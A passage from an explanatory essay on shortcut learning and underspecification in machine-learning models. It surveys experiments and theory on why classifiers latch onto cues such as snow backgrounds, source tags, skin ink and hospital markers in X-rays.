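| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated pictures | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet copies varied more than 20 times as much in accuracy on pixelated pictures as on the ordinary test. Their ordinary scores did little to predict which copies would be most accurate on corrupted pictures. BiT was far more accurate than the ResNets on every stress test, but its copies varied more than theirs on altered contrast and on ObjectNet, so more data and a larger network had not eliminated the variation.

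In the same table, pixelation lowered the ResNets' scores by 56 points on average, while the copies typically differed from that average by two or three. Most of the drop was therefore common to all 50. Some of it occurred because a badly pixelated picture holds less information. The rest could come from structural conflict, or from a training procedure that favours the same fragile solution every time. The spread between copies is good evidence that underspecification exists, but it doesn't measure how much of a model's failure comes from it.

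Retraining with different seeds can also miss underspecification. A logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has a single best set of weights, and training finds it whatever the seed. Fifty retrainings of such a snow detector would produce nearly identical copies that agree on every stress test, even if an animal rule had scored just as well. D'Amour and colleagues accept that changing the seed explores only some of the models that score equally well, and they call their method conservative. Although a large spread in the copies' stress-test results reveals a problem, a small spread is only weak evidence that there is none.

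### Stereotypes that accuracy did not require

The study of language models is stronger evidence because its stress test measured reliance on a particular shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, from different seeds. They then trained each copy further, in 20 separate runs, to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and people's.

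For the stress test, the researchers compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with the same sentence about a man and about a woman. A model that doesn't link the profession with either sex should give both pairs the same similarity score. For each model, the researchers calculated the correlation between the difference in scores and the share of women in each profession in the United States. It was about 0.3 in some models and 0.7 in others. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy was between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent, while the corresponding correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

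Models that relied more on gender were hardly more accurate. The rank correlation between reliance and accuracy was 0.21 on the similarity task and 0.08 on the pronoun task. If there were a structural conflict between accuracy and avoiding stereotypes, one would expect the models that relied more on the stereotype to score clearly better. Builders could apparently have chosen a less stereotyped model without losing accuracy, if they had measured stereotyping. Models built from the same copy of BERT also tended to resemble each other, especially on pronouns. A company that downloads a pretrained language model may therefore inherit a shortcut that its own tests don't cover.

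Much simpler models can also tie on a test score. In the same paper, the researchers built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants, many of which almost always occur together. Swapping one variant for another that almost always occurs with it barely changed accuracy on British participants, who made up most of the training data. Accuracy on participants from other backgrounds varied much more, and the rank correlation between the models' accuracy on the two groups was only 0.135.

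### Two more recent cases

*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that predicts whether a prostate cancer patient will be alive ten years after treatment. The team had records of 85,432 patients. Five clinicians answered a survey about how each feature should affect survival, and after further discussion the team chose nine features, including tumour stage, for which a higher value should never raise predicted survival.

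An ordinary model trained on about 68,000 patients broke this rule. Its predicted survival sometimes went up as the stage of the tumour rose and everything else stayed the same. The researchers then trained a second model with the nine rules as constraints. Both models had an AUC of 0.77, meaning that in 77 per cent of pairs of one patient who survived and one who died, the model gave the survivor the better prospects. The test score was therefore no reason to prefer the model that made medical sense.

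More training data did not solve this problem. Vallon and colleagues trained pairs of models on samples of 100 to 8,000 patients, with 300 samples of each size. The constraints improved the scores slightly in the smallest samples and made no difference to them after that. As the samples grew, the difference between the models' predictions shrank at first but then levelled off above zero. Constraints that contradicted clinical knowledge did lower the score, so the scores could be used to rule out some wrong models, but not to choose between a sensible model and an erratic one. The test patients all came from the same database, however, so the study can't show which model would do better in another hospital system.

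In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model with two billion parameters to 460 hours of recorded audiobooks six times, with different random seeds. Each run started from the same weights, so the seed mainly affected the order of the recordings and which parts of the network were randomly switched off during training. On held-out audiobook recordings, the six models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model with the lowest error rate on the audiobooks had the highest.

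That spread is partly due to Common Voice being harder, since high error rates have more room to vary. Ginjala and colleagues adjusted for this by dividing each test's standard deviation by its average error rate. The result was 1.1 per cent on the easy audiobook test, 4.7 per cent on a harder one and 18.6 per cent on Common Voice. The change of source explains most of the increase.

The usual error bars would not have shown how much results varied between seeds. In a third collection, the models made most errors on Black speakers, and the error rate for this group differed by 4.68 points between seeds. A conventional 95 per cent interval for a single model was only 1.76 points wide, because it reflects which recordings happened to be in the test and treats the model as fixed. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the effect of the seed but did not remove it.

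### Is it a mistake to use the snow?

All this assumes that relying on snow is a fault. One could object that wolves appear on snow more often than pet dogs do, so a sensible observer would take the background into account. In *Contextual Reliability* (2023), Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues make this argument about image recognition in general. People use the background when an object is hidden or ambiguous, and a model that always ignores it loses information. Their main example is a self-driving car that can use the speed of the car in the next lane. That speed is misleading when the other car runs a red light, but it is vital when the other car brakes at a pedestrian crossing, because someone may be stepping out from behind it. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) likewise proposes ways to use such unstable features safely instead of discarding them.

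The objection is right that snow can be evidence, but the imaginary collections above show how weak that evidence may be. In the mixed collection, where 60 per cent of wolves and 50 per cent of huskies are on snow, seeing snow raises the probability of a wolf from 50 to about 55 per cent. That could decide the label when a tree hides most of the animal, but it should never overrule a rule that classifies by the animal and is right 95 times in 100 when the animal is clearly visible. Among the summer wolves and sled dogs, snow instead lowers the probability of a wolf, to about 31 per cent. In the training source, snow made a wolf certain. The snow detector is unreliable because it gives snow the weight that was right for 20 chosen pictures in every other picture too.

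How much weight the model should give to snow therefore depends on where people will use it. Suppose a park wants to sort last winter's pictures from one set of cameras, and its staff know that the only huskies in the area stay in a kennel yard cleared of snow. The snow rule would work well for those pictures, but it would be useless in a phone app that owners use to identify their dogs.

Researchers often don't state the conditions of use. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) examined 287 papers for why researchers called a correlation spurious. In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither thing causes the other, but only 12 papers used a causal definition. More often, researchers called a correlation spurious because it would not hold on new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), was harmful (80) or was not one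 a person would use (53). Some papers gave several of these reasons.

These reasons can lead to different judgements of the same cue. Bell and Wang place the wolf and husky case under relevance, assuming that the background has nothing to do with what the animal is. But a person might well glance at the background too, so the snow is less clearly wrong by the standard of human-likeness. Whether the cue will hold on new data depends on which data, and Bell and Wang point out that no correlation holds under every possible set of conditions. The causal definition doesn't settle the question either, because editing a photograph would not turn a wolf into a husky, whether the edit removed the snow or changed the muzzle.

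People have to choose which conditions matter, and they may disagree. Once they have chosen, the snow rule's accuracy is a matter of fact, and a test on pictures from those conditions can measure it. If they choose the conditions of the mixed collection, the snow rule gets 55 per cent. Bell and Wang's conclusion that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder" therefore goes a little too far when applied to accuracy.

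A correlation can hold in deployment and still be one that people don't want a model to use, because using it causes harm. Bell and Wang give the example of filters for abusive comments. Minority groups are frequent targets of online abuse, so a mention of one helps predict that a comment is abusive. A filter that learns this link may still score well on average on next year's comments while blocking people who simply say they are gay. A test on new data will not reveal the problem if the builders look only at the average score. They would have to measure separately how often the filter blocks harmless comments that mention these groups, and decide how many such errors they will accept.

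## Why does training tend to pick the snow?

Training is more likely to produce some models than others that score equally well. It may produce the same fragile solution every time, which would help explain why all 50 of D'Amour and colleagues' ImageNet networks did worse on pixelated pictures by a similar amount.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) trace this kind of preference to two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input and use it. Models use a highly available feature more than its predictivity justifies. The definition of availability would be circular if a feature counted as available because models use it, so Hermann and colleagues decided in advance which input properties should make a feature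 available, then varied those properties and measured which features the models used.

### A contest between two numbers

Each example in their artificial data has a label *y*, either +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut. The sign of each number usually matches the label, and its predictivity is the probability that it does:

$$\rho_i = P\bigl(y = \operatorname{sign}(z_i)\bigr)$$

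The core feature's predictivity was always 0.9. The network never received the two numbers directly. Hermann and colleagues spread each one over 100 input values, along a random direction *w*, and multiplied it by an amplification α:

$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c$$

Raising α for the shortcut makes it a larger part of the input without making it any more informative.

An ideal classifier would use both features to some extent, so using the shortcut is not in itself a fault. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how far each model departed from the ideal:

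$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

To measure reliance, they gave the model 900 combinations of the two numbers, including many with opposite signs. Reliance is 1 if the model's answers follow only the shortcut, −1 if they follow only the core feature, and 0 if they follow both equally.

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on the amplified one. Networks still showed a shortcut bias when the shortcut's predictivity was 0.85, making it less predictive than the core feature, and its amplification was 64 times the core feature's. The paper's formulas imply that the ideal classifier in this second case gives the core feature about two and a half times the shortcut's weight and is right 90.7 per cent of the time, while a model that used only the shortcut would be right 85 per cent of the time. Availability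 can therefore lead training to a model that scores below the best possible, as well as determine which model it picks when several tie for the best score.

A positive bias doesn't always mean that a model relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature. The ideal classifier's reliance in this setting is about −0.67. The paper plots an example model with a bias of 0.53. With that bias, a model here would have a reliance of −0.14, still leaning slightly towards the core feature. Hermann and colleagues do report that models rely more on the shortcut than on the core feature when the shortcut is available enough.

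With the data held fixed at these settings, adding layers to the network increased the bias. Most networks also have a nonlinear step between layers, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With equally predictive features and an amplification ratio of 32, networks with ReLU or a similar step had a larger shortcut bias than linear networks, whose layers only compute weighted sums. In a separate test, Hermann and colleagues hid the core feature under several layers of random nonlinear transformations, and models favoured a shortcut that was easier to recover.

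### From numbers to pictures

The same team then turned the two numbers into the colours of two shapes, with a circle as the shortcut and a square as the core feature. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pictures with both shapes in random positions. When the colours were equally predictive, the shortcut bias grew as the circle got larger. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network was biased towards the circle even if its colour was less predictive than the square's. A fourfold advantage is much easier to imagine in a real photograph than a 64-fold one.

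They also used Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting birds onto photographs of land or water. The bird's predictivity was 0.99. As the background became more predictive, the networks' accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background fell much further than an ideal classifier's would. Enlarging the bird, blanking out parts of the background or removing the background's colour made the networks rely more on the bird.

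Snow probably had a similar advantage in the wolf photographs. A snowy background can fill most of a picture, and the early-layer features that the classifier used were probably better suited to detecting snow than muzzles. But Ribeiro and colleagues did not vary the amount of snow, so their experiment can't confirm this.

This result may not apply directly to the snow detector, because its logistic regression is linear and linear models showed little bias in the artificial data. But the regression's inputs came from Inception, which is nonlinear. Hermann and colleagues tested a similar arrangement by training only the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet. This network also relied more on the background when the background was easier to use, although the pretraining helped somewhat.

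The small number of photographs also matters. Suppose that snow and the animal each separate all 20 pictures perfectly, but the snow signal is three times as large. Many pairs of weights then fit the data, and the usual penalty on large weights favours the smallest pair. If the output for a wolf on snow must be 1, the smallest pair is 0.3 for snow and 0.1 for the animal. Snow contributes 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 of the output and the animal 0.1, so a husky on snow gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the model labels it a wolf. Hermann and colleagues used 3,200 examples in which the features often disagreed, which is enough information for a linear model to find nearly the right weights whatever the size of the signals.

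### Simplicity bias

Researchers had already described a related tendency called simplicity bias, in which training finds simple rules before complex ones or instead of them. Some thought it helped explain why neural networks work so well on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, defined simplicity precisely and showed how the bias can do harm. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as possible using that feature alone. A feature that needs only one straight line is the simplest, and one that needs a zigzag boundary is more complex.

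In one test, each picture was a handwritten digit stacked above a photograph of a vehicle. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to give the label. Shuffling the digits between test pictures reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling the vehicles made almost no difference. In an artificial dataset, the simple feature allowed at most 95 per cent accuracy and the complex ones allowed 100 per cent, but the networks still used only the simple one.

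This is more extreme than the partial bias Hermann and colleagues measured, and it depends on tasks that Shah and colleagues built to separate simple features sharply from complex ones. A straight boundary is also only one of the things that can make a feature available. The circle and the square carried the same kind of information, and the circle's only advantage was its size.

### Why nonlinear networks lean towards available features

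Hermann and colleagues supported their experiments with a mathematical approximation called the neural tangent kernel. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Training an extremely wide network is approximately the same as predicting each new label from the labels of similar training examples, using a kernel that depends on the network's design to measure similarity. Researchers can use this approximation to calculate how sensitive the predictions are to each feature.

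In the linear network, the sensitivity to the two features was always equal. In the ReLU network, the predictions are more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when this quantity is positive:

$$(a_1\mu_1)^2 - (a_2\mu_2)^2$$

Here *a* is a feature's amplification and μ is the distance of its average value from zero, which rises with predictivity. Availability and predictivity multiply, so more of one can make up for less of the other. If the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85 and the other feature's is 0.9, their μ values are 1.04 and 1.28, and the model favours the shortcut once its amplification is about 24 per cent greater. The result gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. The two sensitivities have equal derivatives up to the eighth and differ only at the ninth, which suggests that a small change in availability has a tiny effect.

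The proof also assumes a two-layer network, a simplified formula for the ReLU kernel, and examples packed tightly around the centre of their class. Taken literally, tight packing means that both features are almost always right, so the theorem compares features that are almost equally predictive. The calculation therefore covers hardly any inputs on which the features disagree, which are the inputs that would show which feature a linear model relies on.

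Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dropped the assumption of tight packing and found a bias in linear networks too. They split a network's output into separate patterns, called eigenfunctions, each with a number λ, its eigenvalue, that sets how fast training learns it. After training for time *t* at learning rate η, the fraction of a pattern still to be learned is

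$$e^{-\eta\lambda t}$$

If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, the model has learned only about 37 per cent of the second pattern by the time it has learned 99 per cent of the first. Lim and colleagues showed that the patterns with the largest eigenvalues come from the largest clusters of examples. If 95 per cent of pictures show wolves on snow or huskies on grass, the model learns the patterns in those pictures first.

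The imbalance can remain after training has finished. Suppose the two common clusters each hold 47.5 per cent of the pictures, the two exceptional ones each hold 2.5 per cent, and the four centres are at right angles to each other and one unit from zero. The paper's formula then gives a common cluster's pattern about 13 times the weight of an exceptional one's if the average variance within clusters is 1, but only 4 per cent more weight if the variance is 0.001. Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear networks are unbiased therefore holds for data that are tightly packed, or plentiful and balanced, but not for linear networks in general.

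In both papers, a larger shortcut is more available. Lim and colleagues put a small patch in the corner of handwritten digits, and their own measure of availability rose as they enlarged the patch from one pixel to 49. On Waterbirds and a dataset of celebrity faces, the labels that a ResNet-18 had in effect learned were also more available than the true ones. This evidence is weaker than an experiment that fixes the shortcut in advance, because Lim and colleagues identified the learned labels by hand from the network's predictions.

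Training may also favour a shortcut because it widens the margin, the distance between a model's decision boundary and the nearest training examples. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) points out that simplicity bias describes early training and doesn't explain why a network fails to learn a better feature later. Cross-entropy, a common loss, keeps falling as a model becomes more confident, even once it gets every label right, so training tends to keep widening the margin. Using the shortcut can widen it further, even when another feature predicts every label correctly. Lim and colleagues accept that this happens but show that penalising confident outputs, however strongly, need not remove the bias. Simplicity bias and the tendency to widen the margin could both operate in the same network.

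### When does a network stop using the shortcut?

A network that learns the snow first might still learn the animal later, but training pushes it less strongly to do so. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied this in *Complexity Matters*, using strings of +1s and −1s. The core feature always gave the label, and a simpler shortcut agreed with the label in a share λ of examples. Once a network has learned the shortcut, it gets most examples right, so little error is left to push it towards the core feature. In their analysis, that push shrinks to a fraction 4λ(1 − λ) of its normal strength. The fraction is 19 per cent when the shortcut agrees 95 per cent of the time, 4 per cent when it agrees 99 per cent of the time, and zero when it always agrees.

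With an unlimited supply of new examples, their networks eventually learned the core feature even at 99 per cent. But they kept the shortcut in a largely separate set of neurons, so "abandoning" a shortcut can just mean relying on it less. The order of learning also varied, and in some tasks the network learned both features at the same time. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition, again in the kernel approximation, for the network to learn the shortcut first. This condition also combines the shortcut's strength with how often it appears.

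The amount of training data also matters. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The description has two parts, the rule itself and the extra information needed to correct the rule's errors. The first part has a fixed length *L*, and the second grows with the number of examples *N*, at *D* bits per example. The animal rule gives the shorter description once

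$$N > \frac{L_{\text{animal}} - L_{\text{snow}}}{D_{\text{snow}} - D_{\text{animal}}}$$

Suppose the snow rule takes 100 bits to describe and a perfect animal rule takes 10,000. If 2 per cent of pictures break the snow pattern, correcting the snow rule's mistakes takes about 0.14 bits per picture, so the animal rule becomes the shorter option overall at about 70,000 pictures. If 10 per cent break it, this happens at about 21,000 pictures, and if none do, the snow rule stays shorter however many pictures there are.

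Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits whose colour served as a shortcut. They estimated the length of each rule from how many examples a network needed to learn that feature alone. They then used these estimates to predict when networks trained on all the features would switch. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across their tests. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks switched gradually.

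More data did not always help. When the pictures also carried complicated watermarks that predicted the label better than the digit's shape did, networks trained on a moderate amount of data used the shape, but those trained on more data used the watermarks. One would expect this in a structural conflict, because training tends to pick a simple shortcut when data are scarce and a complex one when they are plentiful.

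Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, added coloured borders to the ordinary photographs in CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, to vary the shortcut's reliability. They then tested the networks on photographs without borders.

| How often the border colour matched the category | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
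| 100% | 10.2% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy, so a network trained with a perfect shortcut learned nothing useful about the objects. This fits both earlier explanations. The snow in the wolf photographs was also a perfect shortcut.

Truong and Truong's explanation is less convincing than their table. They argue that weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, slowly pushes networks from shortcuts that need large weights to better rules that need smaller ones. But their paper contradicts itself about which kind of rule has the smaller weights. In the main experiment, intermediate penalties should have done best, but they gave 55 to 58 per cent accuracy without borders, while the weakest gave 58 to 69. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group stayed below 10 per cent at every strength they tried. Longer training may not help either, since *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer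 Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) hypothesises that training to a very small loss can strengthen simplicity bias.

The optimiser, the rule that updates the weights, can also affect which feature a network relies on. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, trained the same network with two optimisers on images of handwritten digits in which one extra pixel also indicated the answer. When the digit and the pixel disagreed, the network trained with stochastic gradient descent, the traditional optimiser, mostly followed the digit. The network trained with Muon, a newer and faster optimiser, mostly followed the pixel. Training with stochastic gradient descent picks up the strongest feature first, which here was the digit, while training with Muon picks up features more evenly. With a brighter pixel, Muon instead gave better accuracy on digits alone.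 A feature's availability therefore depends on how the network is trained as well as on the picture.

### What remains unexplained in large pretrained models

These theories mostly describe small networks trained on a single task, with a shortcut the researchers chose. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models trained on between 13 million and 12.8 billion image-caption pairs. The models sorted cars into urban and country types without further training. The test pictures, called UrbanCars, had two possible shortcuts, the background and an extra object such as a traffic light or a cow. The main measure was worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the combination of car, background and object it handled worst.

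Model size was almost uncorrelated with worst-group accuracy (rank correlation 0.05), while the amount of training data was moderately correlated with it (0.41). Three models with 83 to 85 per cent accuracy on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31.2, 73.6 and 86.4 per cent. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger model did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13. Hermann and colleagues found that depth increases bias, which would suggest a less even split, but larger models are not always deeper, and pretraining changes which features are available.

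The link with data volume fits Marty and colleagues' account, including their suggestion that pretraining makes complex features easier to learn later. But how the data is selected seems to matter too. Models trained on one filtered collection of about two billion pairs averaged 78.7 per cent on the worst group, compared with 54.1 per cent for models trained on an unfiltered collection of 2.5 billion. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, which is probably too strong, because the two sets of models may also differ in design.

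None of the theories predicts which of these models will rely on the background. Marty and colleagues' formula, for example, requires two quantities that the study of the 194 models didn't measure: how often country cars appear on country roads in billions of web images, and how much data each model would need to learn a car's shape.

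## Does this happen when nobody arranges it?

This fault also occurs when nobody arranges it. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately chose their photographs so that snow would distinguish the wolves, but nobody arranged for their newsgroup classifier to rely on message headers. Researchers have since found similar accidents in a standard collection of photographs, in hospital X-rays and in medical software already on the market.

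### The tag on the horse pictures

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers trained on it. One used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises the statistics of small patches of an image, and the other was a pretrained neural network. Both had excellent test scores on categories such as horses and cars.

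The researchers made heatmaps showing how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. On some horse pictures, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner. That corner contained a source tag, a line of text naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one, and nobody had noticed for almost a decade.

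Editing the pictures confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, as the heatmaps had suggested. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened its "horse" prediction but barely changed the network's. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

Most horse pictures had no tag, so the classifier also needed other cues. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped its heatmaps by similarity and found that it sometimes used the horse and rider, sometimes the tag, and sometimes hurdles and other riding scenery. A single accuracy figure for horses averages over all these cases.

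The neural network did not use the tag, but it used a different shortcut. It accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the edges of the others. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network learned to treat blue padding as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had introduced this shortcut themselves in a routine technical step. They missed it when they checked the heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye, and found it only by grouping the heatmaps automatically.

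### Ink around a mole

The surgical ink that D'Amour and colleagues cite as a case of structural conflict has also misled a network approved as a medical device in Europe. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested this network, which had learned to recognise melanoma from more than 120,000 pictures. They photographed the same 130 lesions with and without violet marker on the skin, then cropped the marked pictures to remove the ink. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

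| Pictures | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Harmless moles flagged as melanoma (of 107) |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 |
| With ink, then cropped | 23 | 3 |

Ink more than tripled the false alarms. The lesions were the same each time, so differences between patients can't explain the increase. Winkler and colleagues suspect that ink was more common on melanomas than on moles in the training pictures, but they did not check. The cropped pictures also caused fewer false alarms than the unmarked ones. Something else in the surrounding skin may have misled the network, or the lesion may have been easier to judge when it filled the picture.

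The problem looks smaller when measured by AUC, the share of melanoma and mole pairs in which the network gives the melanoma the higher score. Ink lowered the AUC only from 0.969 to 0.922 because it raised the scores of moles and melanomas alike. Most pairs stayed in the right order, but many moles crossed the threshold for a warning.

### Which hospital took the X-ray?

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. About 34 per cent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 per cent from Indiana. The hospital an X-ray came from was therefore a useful clue to the diagnosis.

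The researchers trained a network on Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays together. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from both sources combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from NIH. On X-rays from Indiana, a source not included in its training, its AUC was 0.815.

The joint score can exceed the scores at both hospitals because AUC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. Based on the numbers of X-rays and the pneumonia rates, the patient with pneumonia was at Mount Sinai and the other was at the NIH in about 73 per cent of these pairs. A model that recognises the hospital can rank all of those pairs correctly without examining the lungs. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

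Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9 per cent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH pictures into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty.

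Using X-rays from a single hospital might not have helped either. Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department had portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network correctly identified which of the two each of 6,254 X-rays came from. Pneumonia was also more common among the ward patients, at 41 per cent compared with 33 per cent in the emergency department.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the researchers drew five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate at 5 per cent in every sample but divided the cases differently between the hospitals.

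| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did better on the ordinary test when the hospital an X-ray came from more strongly predicted the diagnosis. Its results in Indiana seem to have got worse, but Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, and the confidence intervals for the balanced sample and the most unequal samples overlap. There is therefore stronger evidence that the shortcut inflates the test score than that it harms accuracy elsewhere.

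On the original, unsampled data, the jointly trained network scored 0.815 in Indiana, higher than the networks trained only on Mount Sinai X-rays (0.756) or only on NIH X-rays (0.725), though again the intervals are wide. It may therefore have been the best of the three, even though its test score overstated how well it would do there. Both single-hospital networks did about as well in Indiana as on their own hospital's test.

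### COVID-19 from two sources

In 2020 several teams published classifiers that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with apparently high accuracy. The teams took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of everyone else from another, so any systematic difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly, as snow had matched the wolves.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way. They used 408 positive X-rays, collected from figures in scientific publications and other online sources, and took the negatives from the NIH's collection of 112,120 X-rays. The networks did well on held-out X-rays from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive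 only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease on it.

The markers for left and right were one of the cues, as in the hospital study. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between one COVID-positive X-ray and one negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

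Simpler models, including a logistic regression on a pretrained network's features, did no better on the Spanish X-rays. Training on the Spanish X-rays, where positives and negatives came from the same region, did not help either. Those networks also did well on held-out Spanish X-rays and poorly on X-rays from the original two sources. The Spanish negatives all came from a single hospital and the positives from several, at different times, and the networks may have exploited these differences.

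DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut. Networks could tell a patient's sex from X-rays at new hospitals as well as at familiar ones. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a network that relies on sex will score better at both, even though sex is not a sign of infection in the lungs.

Shortcuts vary between collections. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested four sets of COVID-19 X-rays for two cues, image sharpness and contrast. Both cues predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public set assembled by computer scientists, but neither did in the other three, which were curated by medical professionals. This is encouraging, although it covers only two cues. However, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites shortcuts as a major reason why a review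 one year into the pandemic found so few clinically usable models.

### Hip fractures and scanners

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, built a classifier with the same two parts as the snow detector. Inception turned each X-ray into features, and a logistic regression used them to predict whether the patient had a fracture. The team trained the classifier on 17,587 X-rays, 572 of which showed a fracture. Its AUC on new patients was 0.78.

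The same features also predicted how the hospital had handled the patient. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model and 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. Hospital records of this kind predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89 without any X-ray, which was better than the image classifier.

To find out how much the classifier depended on such information, Badgeley and colleagues used matching, a method from clinical research. They kept the 207 test X-rays with fractures and chose a similar number without fractures, matching the patients on more and more variables. Matching on a variable makes it useless as a clue, and researchers can do this without knowing where the variable shows up in the pixels.

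| How the comparison patients were chosen | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Same age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar in weight, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar in scanner, priority and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, so the classifier had learned little or nothing about fractures themselves. Matching only on age and sex, a common precaution, would not have revealed this. But the scanner was one of many variables in the last step, so the study can't show how much of the classifier's success came from the scanner alone.

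The classifier's design may have made this result more likely. To save time, the team compressed Inception's 2,048 features into the ten combinations that varied most between X-rays. The scanner's model was the best predictor of eight of those ten. A fracture can be a thin line in one part of the bone, and shrinking the pictures and compressing the features may have removed much of the information about it. In that case, no classifier available to the training process could detect fractures well, and training found the best rule it could from the remaining information.

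Badgeley and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a different hip-fracture model, by Gale and colleagues from Australia. Its AUC stayed at 0.99 when they matched patients in the test data, so it clearly did not depend on the recorded variables. Fewer variables were available for matching, though, and the model could still depend on something nobody recorded. Gale and colleagues had used another network to crop each X-ray to the hip joint, and they kept the cropped pictures at a much higher resolution. They also had about twice as many training pictures, 12 per cent of them with fractures instead of 3 per cent.

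### When the label is the proxy

The labels in these cases were mostly right. The pictures labelled "horse" did show horses, and the problem was what else the pictures contained. A model can also perform a proxy task because the label records something other than what its builders want to know.

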